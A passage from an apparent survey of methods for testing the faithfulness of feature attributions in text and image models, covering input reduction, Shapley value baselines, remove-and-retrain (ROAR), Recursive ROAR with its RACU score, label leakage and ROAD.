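Suppose an attribution ranked "did" first and the rationale consisted of that word alone. Its sufficiency, as DeYoung and colleagues define it, would be 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Lower is better, so "did" scores better than even the complete question, whose sufficiency is zero. Comprehensiveness has the reverse problem with "Broncos", the word that identifies the team. Removing it raised one confidence by 0.02 and lowered the other by 0.01, so its comprehensiveness is close to zero.

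An ordinary attribution can miss such fragments because it ranks the words once, on the full text, whereas input reduction ranks them again after every deletion. These rankings can change abruptly. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word was deleted.

The models in these experiments had no pretraining. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the reduction with two pretrained Transformers, BERT and XLNet, on six question-answering datasets. With BERT, SQuAD questions shrank from 11.54 tokens to 2.32, and in 85% of cases the model was more confident on the fragment than on the original. The search partly explains the 85%, because at each step it deletes the word whose removal leaves confidence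 highest.

The empty string was the most common SQuAD fragment, at 40%. A rationale with no words can therefore have a perfect sufficiency score. If the question counts as the text, Carton's normalisation cannot correct this, because the null difference is zero.

### Overconfidence or a real signal

Feng and colleagues attribute the fragments to overconfidence. Training raises the probabilities a model gives to the correct labels of real examples, but includes no examples on which the model should have low confidence. Its confidence on a nonsensical input therefore does not reliably indicate whether the input contains any evidence. Overfitting late in training does not seem to be the cause, since the question-answering model produced similar fragments earlier in training.

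They tried to correct the behaviour by fine-tuning on the fragments. Entropy, written $\mathbb{H}$, is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all labels. The new objective rewards correct predictions on the regular examples $(\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y})$ and high entropy on the reduced ones $\tilde{\mathcal{X}}$:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in(\mathcal{X},\mathcal{Y})} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}\in\tilde{\mathcal{X}}} \mathbb{H}\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

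The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Accuracy on regular examples hardly changed (from 77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD, and by less than 0.1 on the other two). Feng and colleagues then ran input reduction again on the fine-tuned models. The fragments grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. Input reduction now shortened the question about Tesla to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Human scores on the fragments rose to 51.61 on SQuAD and 51.85 on VQA but fell slightly on neutral SNLI pairs. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts had no such effect.

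This result matters for deletion tests because fine-tuning changed how the model responds to fragments but left its accuracy on ordinary questions about the same. A sufficiency score measures the response to fragments, so it can change a great deal while the model's accuracy on whole texts stays the same. However, fine-tuning may also have changed how the model uses whole questions, and equal accuracy does not rule that out.

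Longpre and colleagues doubt the overconfidence explanation. Earlier studies had found that the confidence of pretrained Transformers matches their accuracy better, including on unfamiliar data, yet these models produced fragments just as short. (Those studies measured averages, which are weak evidence about inputs that a search has picked for high confidence.) The fragments were also far from random, since those from two training runs with different random seeds were 57.1% similar, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions. Models trained on one dataset also did better on fragments from another than on random fragments of the same length, and the improvement was 46.6% of the gap between random fragments and full questions. When Longpre and colleagues penalised confidence on fragments, F1 on datasets from other sources fell by 2.7 points on average, though the effect varied widely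 between training sets. They conclude that some fragments may contain a useful signal that people cannot see.

There is stronger evidence of this for images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues kept 5% of the pixels in each small photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset and set the rest to zero. Networks trained on whole images classified these remnants as accurately as the originals. New networks trained on the remnants alone lost little accuracy on remnants of unseen images. The scattered pixels therefore contained real information about the CIFAR-10 classes, although people could not recognise anything in them. Feng and colleagues had not run this test on text. If "did" carried such information, its good sufficiency score would be partly justified.

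### Splitting the drop in two

The out-of-distribution objection takes a more exact form as an equation. Let $f(x)$ now be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text $x$, let $x \setminus r$ be the text after deletion of the tokens $r$, and let $\tilde{x}$ be a natural text with other words in their place. Adding and subtracting $f(\tilde{x})$ gives

$$f(x) - f(x \setminus r) = \underbrace{\big[f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\big]}_{\text{natural replacement}} + \underbrace{\big[f(\tilde{x}) - f(x \setminus r)\big]}_{\text{natural versus deleted}}$$

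The first term is the drop that the natural replacement causes. The second is the further change from the natural text to the text with the deletion, and it can be positive or negative. Since many natural texts fit the same gap, $f(\tilde{x})$ is best read as an average over them. The equation holds for any choice of $\tilde{x}$, so it is not evidence that the second term is large.

The second term can reverse a comparison when it differs between deletions. If it were the same for every deletion, it would raise or lower all scores equally and leave comparisons unchanged. In an example with invented figures, the review "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" again has a probability of 0.90 for the negative class. Attribution A ranks "routine" first, and attribution B ranks "effort" first.

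| | A removes "routine" | B removes "effort" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with natural replacements | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Probability after deletion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| First term | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Second term | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Measured drop | 0.25 | 0.35 |

This classifier's output hardly changes when "effort" is replaced with "film" or "story", but it does change when "effort" is deleted and the review breaks off after "routine". B therefore scores higher than A on the deletion test (0.35 to 0.25), although A scores higher with natural replacements (0.30 to 0.05). Comparing against random deletions, the usual baseline, does not remove the problem unless they happen to make the text as strange as the deletions being tested.

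The same split applies to sufficiency, where the natural text keeps the rationale and replaces everything else. For "did", the natural texts would be other questions about the paragraph that contain the word, such as "When did Astor invest?" If the model gave "Colorado Springs experiments" an average probability of 0.20 on those questions (also an invented figure), the first term would be 0.58 and the second −0.71. They add up to the −0.13 that makes "did" look like an excellent rationale.

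DeYoung and colleagues use the same trained model for all fractions of deleted text. Hooker and colleagues described this confound for images in 2019, and they train a new model for each fraction.

### The case for unusual inputs

A defender of deletion tests can accept the equation and still see nothing wrong with the score. A trained model produces an output for every input, including "did", using the same weights it applies to ordinary questions. Its response to a deletion is therefore a fact about the model, even if nobody would write the shortened text. Feng and colleagues take a similar view of "Broncos". They blame the model rather than the attribution, because leave-one-out gives the word a low score when the model's prediction depends little on it.

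Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, develop this argument for Shapley values, a way of sharing out a model's output that comes from game theory. One adds the features of an input in every possible order and records how much the output changes as each feature joins. The feature's Shapley value is its average change. This requires an output for inputs in which only some features are known, so the others need values from somewhere. If $T$ is the set of known features and $\bar{T}$ the rest, there are two candidates:

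$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}}) \mid X_T = x_T\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})\big]$$

The conditional version on the left replaces missing values with ones that usually occur with the known values. The marginal version on the right draws replacements from the data while ignoring the known values, which can produce combinations that never occur.

Janzing and colleagues favour the marginal version and show why with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. The two features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the conditional average is 1/2 when no feature is known. It rises to 1 when $x_2$ becomes known, because $x_1$ must then be 1 as well. Learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ doesn't change the average, so the Shapley value of $x_2$, which averages over the two orders, is 1/4. With the marginal version, learning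 $x_2$ never changes the average, so its Shapley value is 0. But the marginal version has to evaluate the function at (0, 1), an input with probability zero.

Janzing and colleagues justify using the marginal average by distinguishing a feature of an object in the world from the number fed into the program. Two features may be inseparable in the world, but anyone can set the program's inputs independently and watch the output. The causal inference literature calls the marginal average the effect of an intervention on the inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the opposite choice for cases in which changing one feature in the real world would change others, and it counts those indirect effects as part of the explanation. Janzing and colleagues leave them out because they ask only how the program's output depends on its inputs.

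The example also shows a weakness of natural replacements. Suppose the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied only on the word "Posting", and "Host" almost always followed it. A language model filling the gap before "Host" would nearly always put "Posting" back. The first term of the equation would then be close to zero for the only word the classifier uses, while plain deletion would reveal the classifier's reliance on it. Scores based on natural replacements therefore depend on how replaceable a word is in the language as well as how much the classifier relies on it.

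Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and they give an experiment for each purpose. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values, and recorded the predicted risk. This is nearly a deletion test with the mean as the replacement. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones, which can give credit to features the model doesn't use.

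For the second, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes, because the fitted model used only some of the genes in each correlated group. This suits a biologist who wants to learn from the data which genes matter, but a rejected applicant wants to understand the bank's model. Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model "the best choice for most applications of explainable AI".

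### From loan applications to sentences

Part of this argument applies directly to text. A faithful attribution describes a model rather than English, so researchers can learn about the model from inputs that nobody would write. Showing that the shortened text is unnatural is therefore not enough to refute a deletion test.

The experiments carry over less well, because both papers tested linear models. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the marginal Shapley value of feature $i$ is exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, and setting that feature to its mean lowers the output by the same amount. The loan test therefore measures how well the marginal version predicts a change that it already computes. Janzing and colleagues used the same formula as the correct answer when they compared the two versions, so the marginal version was almost certain to score better.

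A linear model also responds to a change in one feature in the same way whatever the values of the other features, so its behaviour on an impossible loan application follows from coefficients it learned on real ones. A neural network need not behave this way, and two networks that agree on ordinary inputs can differ on strange ones. In Carter's experiment, one network classified its own 5% remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained separately, reached only 25.8% on them. Text models seem less arbitrary. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a different kind of network, it made the same prediction for 81.3% of them.

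The replacements differ too. Janzing and colleagues fill each gap with values from real data, so each value is familiar and only the combination may be new. The closest equivalent in text would be to replace "routine" with words from other reviews. A mask token or a zero vector, by contrast, is itself unfamiliar. Janzing and colleagues also say that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after one specifies what the input should be instead. Their argument permits unusual inputs but does not establish that the mask token, or any other replacement function, is the right one. Chen and colleagues would also prefer to avoid unrealistic inputs, and they suggest looking for independent factors behind the features, since one could change those factors without producing unrealistic inputs.

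The defence holds if the question is how a trained model responds to a particular edit. A deletion score measures that response directly for the chosen replacement function, and the response can matter in its own right, for instance when users send half-typed questions to a search system. The objection is about faithfulness, meaning which words the model used to reach its prediction on the intact text. This is closer to what Hase and colleagues think people expect to learn from an explanation. A deletion score can rank attributions by faithfulness only to the extent that the second term is small or about equal across the attributions being compared, and neither condition follows from the model having an output for every input.

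## Remove-and-retrain, from images to text

One way to make shortened inputs familiar to a model is to train it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for images in a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They removed the supposedly important pixels from every image in a dataset, including the training images, and trained a new network on what remained. The new network has only seen altered images, so if it is less accurate than the original, the cause is probably the loss of information.

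### Retraining on altered images

Hooker and colleagues object that the usual deletion test breaks a basic assumption of machine learning, that training and test data come from the same distribution. ROAR restores the assumption in four steps:

1. Train a network on the intact images and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, overwrite the highest-scored pixels, up to a fixed fraction, with the mean value of each colour channel.
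3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The image experiments removed the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that an attribution method ranked most important, then trained five networks at each setting because results vary between training runs. The better the attribution, the more accuracy should fall. Random pixels and a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in an image, served as baselines that don't depend on the network.

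The experiments trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs), Food 101 and Birdsnap (a collection of bird species). They covered 18 ways of scoring pixels and two versions of the test, one that removed the top-scored pixels and one that kept them instead. This required 540 altered datasets and about 2,700 training runs.

The random baseline shows how much retraining matters. On intact ImageNet images, the network was 76.68% accurate. When Hooker and colleagues overwrote a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still held enough information to recover most of the lost accuracy. The whole 63-point difference can't be attributed to the original network's unfamiliarity with such images, however, because the retrained network may have learned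 to use pixels that the original one ignored.

### Attributions that lose to random removal

The table gives test accuracy after removal of 90% of the pixels and retraining. Lower is better for the attribution.

| Pixels removed by | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing removed) | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random choice | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
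| Gradients | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad (gradients) | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

Hooker and colleagues report that gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network) all did worse than random choice at every fraction of pixels removed. Their figures support this except at 10% removed, where guided backpropagation beat random choice on all three datasets by between 0.4 and 1.6 points.

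SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better. On Food 101, a network retrained without the 90% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad applied to gradients still reached 83.14% accuracy. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random choice.

Squaring discards the sign of a score. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single attribution, without averaging, was enough to lift all three basic methods slightly above random choice. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues explain why in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so without squaring, pixels with large negative scores are removed last. These pixels are often evidence for a class that shares some features with the correct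 one, so a retrained network can learn to use them and its accuracy stays high.

The original ROAR results fit this explanation. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels ranked by integrated gradients, a retrained network reached 62.64% accuracy on Birdsnap. It reached 60.30% with only the bottom 10%, and about 38% with a random 10%. Both ends of the ranking therefore held much more information than a random sample, and ROAR penalises the method for the information left in the low-ranked pixels.

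Cai and colleagues reproduced the worse-than-random results on three collections of small images. When they kept the top-scored pixels instead of removing them, integrated gradients came out best. They count this in favour of their procedure because theory had led them to expect it, but that reasoning is partly circular, since the test is supposed to check the theory. On one image Transformer, their procedure also put integrated gradients close to random. Still, the verdict against integrated gradients depends on the order of removal, which readers could not have known from the first ROAR results.

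### Redundant words and the recursive version

If accuracy does not fall after removal, ROAR cannot tell whether the removed features were uninformative or other features contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that some simple models, such as one that ignores part of its input, would require recomputing the attribution after each retraining. Their experiments were too large for this, and they considered it unnecessary for deep networks.

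In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) thought that text made it necessary to recompute the attribution after each round of masking and retraining. Their example is the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose an attribution ranks "great" first and "movie" second. After ROAR masks both words, a retrained model can still classify the review from "I really liked it" alone. This makes the attribution look poor, but it may have been right, because the original model didn't need "liked" when "great" was present.

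Their version, Recursive ROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a model and compute the attribution for every text.
2. Put the mask token in place of the highest-scored 10% of tokens.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Compute the attribution again with the new model, mask a further 10%, and return to step 3. Earlier masks stay in place.

The loop ends when every token is masked, and random masking provides the baseline. In the example, the second model was trained without "great" in this review and has to rely on something else. A faithful attribution for that model should give "liked" a high score, so "liked" is masked next. Madsen and colleagues masked tokens instead of deleting them to keep each text the same length, since length can itself be a clue to the label.

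They checked the method on artificial data from the original ROAR experiments. Each example is a vector of 16 features with a label $y$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & z > 0 \\ 0 & z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random draws for each example, while $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed vectors. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only the first four features contain $z$, which determines the label. These four are redundant because each contains the same $z$. A correct ranking removes them first, in any order.

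Hooker and colleagues had set the removal orders for these data by hand. Madsen and colleagues instead used the weights of a linear model as the attribution. ROAR then gave a worse curve than the correct removal order did, while Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the correct order.

However, the correct order in this experiment reflects the data rather than the linear model. The other twelve features contain the shared noise $\eta$, and a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the first four. The model will therefore usually give these twelve features some weight, and a faithful attribution should give them some credit. The experiment shows that recursion finds all the features that are informative about the label, which is slightly different from describing the original model.

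Masking 10% of tokens at a time is also a compromise, because the only sure way to catch every redundancy is to mask one token, retrain and repeat. Madsen and colleagues did this only for the first ten tokens. On one of their tasks, masking about 30 tokens in a single step by gradient scores left RoBERTa's accuracy at 65%, whereas masking ten tokens one by one lowered it to 30%. They report that the finer steps changed the numbers but not their general conclusions.

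### The relative area between curves

Recursive ROAR yields a curve of performance against the share of tokens masked. To reduce it to one number, Madsen and colleagues measure the area between the curve for random masking and the curve for the attribution. They then divide by the area that an ideal attribution would enclose if it brought performance down to its lowest level at once. They call the result the relative area between curves, or RACU:

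$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \frac{w_i}{2}\,(g_i + g_{i+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \frac{w_i}{2}\,(h_i + h_{i+1})}$$

There are $I$ masking levels, and $w_i$ is the distance from level $i$ to the next. Let $b_i$ be the performance at level $i$ under random masking, $p_i$ the performance when the attribution determines what is masked, and $b_I$ the performance with everything masked. Then $g_i = b_i - p_i$ is the gap between the two curves, and $h_i = b_i - b_I$ is the gap for the ideal attribution.

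Take an invented case with three levels:

| Tokens masked | Random ($b_i$) | Attribution ($p_i$) | $g_i$ | $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Each step has a width of 0.5. The numerator is 0.25 × (0 + 0.15) + 0.25 × (0.15 + 0) = 0.075, and the denominator is 0.25 × (0.40 + 0.20) + 0.25 × (0.20 + 0) = 0.20. RACU is 0.075/0.20, or 37.5%. An attribution that performs the same as random masking scores zero, and one whose curve lies above the random curve gets a negative score.

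The measure is only roughly independent of the step size, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as independent. Both curves start from the same unmasked performance, so even the best attribution can't capture the full area in the first step. In the example, an attribution that brought performance down to 0.50 at the first step would score 50%, not 100%. With steps of 10% and a random curve that falls in a straight line, the highest possible score would be 90%. RACU scores from studies with different step sizes are therefore not quite comparable.

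The denominator also causes problems when random masking hardly lowers performance. It is then close to zero, and Madsen and colleagues warn that this makes the score unstable.

### Eight datasets and two models

They tested four attributions on eight datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and IMDB contain film reviews, and two other datasets consist of hospital records from which the model has to recognise diabetes or a type of anaemia. SNLI contains sentence pairs, and the three bAbI tasks consist of questions about short artificial stories, where the answer depends on one, two or three sentences. The models were RoBERTa and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. They trained every combination with five random seeds. The table gives the mean RACU in percent. It has no attention column for RoBERTa because there is no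 single obvious way to get one score per token from its many attention layers.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: input × gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: input × gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
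| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

The same attribution method can do well on one model and badly on another. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −13.9% for the LSTM, the worst of four methods, and 56.7% for RoBERTa, the best of three. The task matters as much as the model. For RoBERTa, integrated gradients ranked first on both collections of film reviews and last on all three bAbI tasks. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one attribution method in general, and that researchers have to measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

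The SNLI figures are less dramatic when converted to performance. Madsen and colleagues masked only one sentence of each pair, and the other sentence alone predicts the label well, so the LSTM's score fell only from 78% on intact pairs to 67% with the first sentence fully masked. Over that 11-point range, a RACU of −13.9% means that its curve was, on average, at most about 1.5 points above random masking. RoBERTa's performance ranged from 91% to 71%, so its RACU of 56.7% corresponds to an average of up to 11 points below random masking.

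The signs of the attribution scores may also have affected these results. As Madsen and colleagues define them, input times gradient and integrated gradients can produce negative scores, whereas the gradient scores are vector lengths and, like attention weights, are never negative. The two methods that allow negative scores are also the ones whose faithfulness fell below zero on SNLI with the LSTM. We would expect this if words with large negative scores stayed in the text and helped the retrained model, as Cai and colleagues found for pixels. Sign cannot be the whole explanation, because the same two methods did well on SNLI with RoBERTa.

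Integrated gradients did much better here than in the image experiments, with a positive score in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. But it needs about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, and on several tasks it was significantly less faithful. Madsen and colleagues think the extra computation is rarely worthwhile.

Some of the scores are very uncertain. With RoBERTa, the 95% confidence interval is about −14% to 32% for input times gradient on anaemia, and −77% to −10% for integrated gradients on bAbI-3. RoBERTa did not learn bAbI-3 reliably, and its accuracy varied widely between seeds even on the intact texts.

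Recursion made a clear difference on the diabetes records, which are over 2,000 tokens long and often repetitive. Gradients did not beat random masking with plain ROAR, but they scored above 57% for both models with the recursive version.

### Earlier verdicts against attention

Attention had the highest score of the four attributions for the LSTM on five of the eight datasets, and did poorly compared with the best method only on SST. This is hard to reconcile with several earlier papers that found attention unfaithful in the same type of network. Madsen and colleagues review the tests those papers used and criticize each one.

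Jain and Wallace ran two experiments on attention weights in 2019. In the first, they compared the weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores and found little correlation. As they acknowledged, nobody knew whether those other scores were faithful, so the disagreement does not show which is wrong. In the second, they replaced a trained network's attention weights with very different ones, and the prediction often stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the network might never produce such weights on any input. This is the out-of-distribution objection applied to attention weights instead of text.

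Later tests avoided that objection by training networks to predict well with misleading attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the weights could not change much without hurting performance, but Pruthi and colleagues found that they could. Madsen and colleagues reply that a network trained to mislead is no longer the ordinary network whose attention researchers wanted to evaluate.

Recursive ROAR avoids these faults, and its result is a good reason to drop the general claim that attention is unfaithful, but it does not support the claim that attention is generally faithful. The score of 7.6% on the anaemia records is barely above random masking, and the result covers only one design, with a single attention layer directly below the output. The test may also favour attention slightly because of the labels.

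### Masks that reveal the label

If an attribution is faithful, masking the evidence it identifies should make a retrained model perform worse. On bAbI-3, however, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when the masked share reached 60%. Madsen and colleagues put this down to label leakage, because they compute each attribution for the correct label in both training and test texts. If "bad" is strong evidence for a negative label, the method masks it in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones, as in "not bad at all". A retrained model can then learn that any review still containing "bad" is positive.

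The effect can be large even for a weak clue. Madsen and colleagues imagine that "and" occurs somewhat more often in positive reviews, so an attribution marks it as important there but not in negative reviews. Once the method has masked every "and" in the positive reviews, any remaining "and" is certain to be in a negative one. The recursive version can partly repair this because the next model will rely heavily on "and". The method will then mask the remaining occurrences, but only if the attribution is faithful and ranks "and" high enough in every text.

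Computing the attributions for the predicted label would have a drawback, because the score would then depend on how accurate the model was. Where the model was wrong, the test would remove the words that misled it, and performance would improve for that reason.

For images, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, put the problem in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the pattern of masked positions and $x'$ the masked input, then

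$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained model can be. ROAR is meant to measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining features. The second term is the information the mask pattern alone gives about the class. The third term can cancel the second only if the mask pattern is hard to recover from the masked input.

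In their example, a model must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest leaves a gap on the side where the object was. A retrained model can infer the answer from the position of the gap, so its accuracy hardly falls and the good attribution gets a bad score.

Rong and colleagues show that the third term is zero whenever removed pixels are filled with a value reserved for missing pixels. In text, the mask token is such a value. The input to a model retrained on masked reviews always shows which positions the attribution method selected, so Recursive ROAR is a worst case under this analysis.

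ROAD fills the gaps left by removed pixels with noisy estimates that are hard to tell from real pixels. In the ROAD experiments, retraining after this step changed the results little, so the method leaves it out and saves up to 99% of the computation. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, a benchmark of such tests, reports that ROAD did no better than simple baselines across a wider range of models and datasets.

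Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more. That may hold for each attribution on its own, but a ranking can still be wrong if some attributions leak more than others. Attention weights don't depend on the label, while the three gradient-based attributions are computed for the correct label. The gradient-based masks are therefore more likely to reveal that label, which could explain part of attention's lead.

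A test of this kind can also be too generous for a reason other than leakage. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example with three features $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals $a$ in 90% of cases when $c$ is 1, and equals $b$ in 90% of cases when $c$ is 0. An explanation that selects $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0 gets the best possible ROAR score, because removing the selected feature leaves nothing that helps to predict the label, and a retrained model can only guess. But the explanation omits $c$, which determines which of the other two features matters. Recursion would not expose the omission, because performance is already at its lowest after the first removal.

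### A new model at every step

Because of retraining, the network being evaluated is not the one that produced the attributions. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very probably informative to the original network too. Madsen and colleagues are more explicit, and say that Recursive ROAR can be used to evaluate an attribution method for an architecture on a task, but not for a particular trained model. The confidence intervals indicate what to expect from another model with the same architecture trained on the same task.

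The difference matters for anyone explaining a single deployed model. For example, an attribution that ranks "Posting" first correctly describes the newsgroup classifier that relied on that word. A classifier retrained without it could rely on "Host" or "Re" instead and do nearly as well, so plain ROAR would give the attribution a low score. Recursive ROAR would also remove "Host" and "Re" and would give a better score, but partly for words that the deployed classifier may never have used. Retraining deals with the unfamiliar input, but it changes the question to whether the attribution method finds the information in the data that models of this type can use.

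The computation required also limits the method. After every step, one has to fine-tune the model again, which is difficult for large language models, and recompute attributions for the entire dataset, which Madsen and colleagues consider infeasible for slow methods such as exact Shapley values. For RoBERTa on IMDB, they list a computing time of 10 minutes for gradients and over two hours for integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that researchers have applied retraining tests only at small scale for this reason, but still counts them among the more defensible tests because they control for distribution shift.

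Some methods reduce or avoid retraining. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of an image classifier, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the usual training time, which made the procedure about 100 times faster. Because the other layers don't change, the result is also more informative about the original network. For text, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar later ran the same masking loop without any retraining, on a model they had already fine-tuned on masked texts.

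### Does blurring an attribution improve it?

A more recent objection is that ROAR gives some attributions better scores because of their shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It implies that altering an attribution without using the model or the data again, for example by blurring a heatmap, cannot add information about the model. If blurring regularly improves the ROAR score, a better score is not by itself evidence that an attribution is more informative about the model.

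They blurred heatmaps in two ways, with a Gaussian filter and by replacing each value with the highest value nearby. They used three image collections, nine heatmaps (including baselines such as random scores) and three removal fractions, for a total of 81 comparisons. The Gaussian filter lowered the retrained network's accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of them, and the other filter did so in 74. ROAD was just as susceptible, with scores improving in 78 and 76 comparisons. An earlier sign of this appeared in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where an attribution method scored slightly worse than two others with smoother heatmaps, but caught up after its own heatmaps were smoothed.

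Blurring may really improve a heatmap, because filtering out noise can make the ranking better even though it adds no information. The inequality does not exclude this. But Song and colleagues also compared two kinds of random removal, neither of which involves the model. On photographs of birds, removing a random 50% of single pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. The rectangle does more damage because a pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so a network can do without it as long as they remain.

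This casts some doubt on the best results in the original study. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods chose more scattered pixels. Part of the two methods' large advantage may come from how compact the removed regions were. Random blocks would have been a fairer baseline for them.

The theoretical part of the critique also applies to text, because it doesn't depend on the input being an image. An attribution for a review can likewise score better without being more informative about the model. It is an open question whether blurring has this effect on text. Song and colleagues tested only images, and they expect that the bias may take a different form for other kinds of input.

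The effect may be weaker in text, because adjacent words are much less alike than adjacent pixels, and redundant words are often further apart. In the film review, "great" and "liked" are in different sentences, so masking a run of words around "great" would leave "liked" in place. Recursive ROAR also removes redundant words in later rounds, wherever they are. But RoBERTa learned in pretraining to guess masked words from their context, which is probably easier when the words on either side are intact. An attribution that picks whole phrases could then do more damage than one that picks scattered words of equal importance. Madsen and colleagues used randomly chosen single tokens as their baseline, the counterpart of random pixels. Adding a second baseline that masks random runs of adjacent words would show how much of a RACU score comes from how the masked words are grouped.

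## Counterfactual training and the choice of how to remove a token

Recursive ROAR trains a new network at every masking level. Hase and colleagues instead train one network on both whole and shortened texts and run the deletion test on it. They also give a different reason for avoiding unfamiliar inputs.

### What the random seed decides

Hooker and colleagues had objected that a drop in performance could come from lost information or from unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model the cause is unambiguous, because the output changed when words were replaced. Asking how the model would have responded if its training data had contained shortened texts means asking about a different model. Up to this point, they agree with those who defend using unusual inputs.

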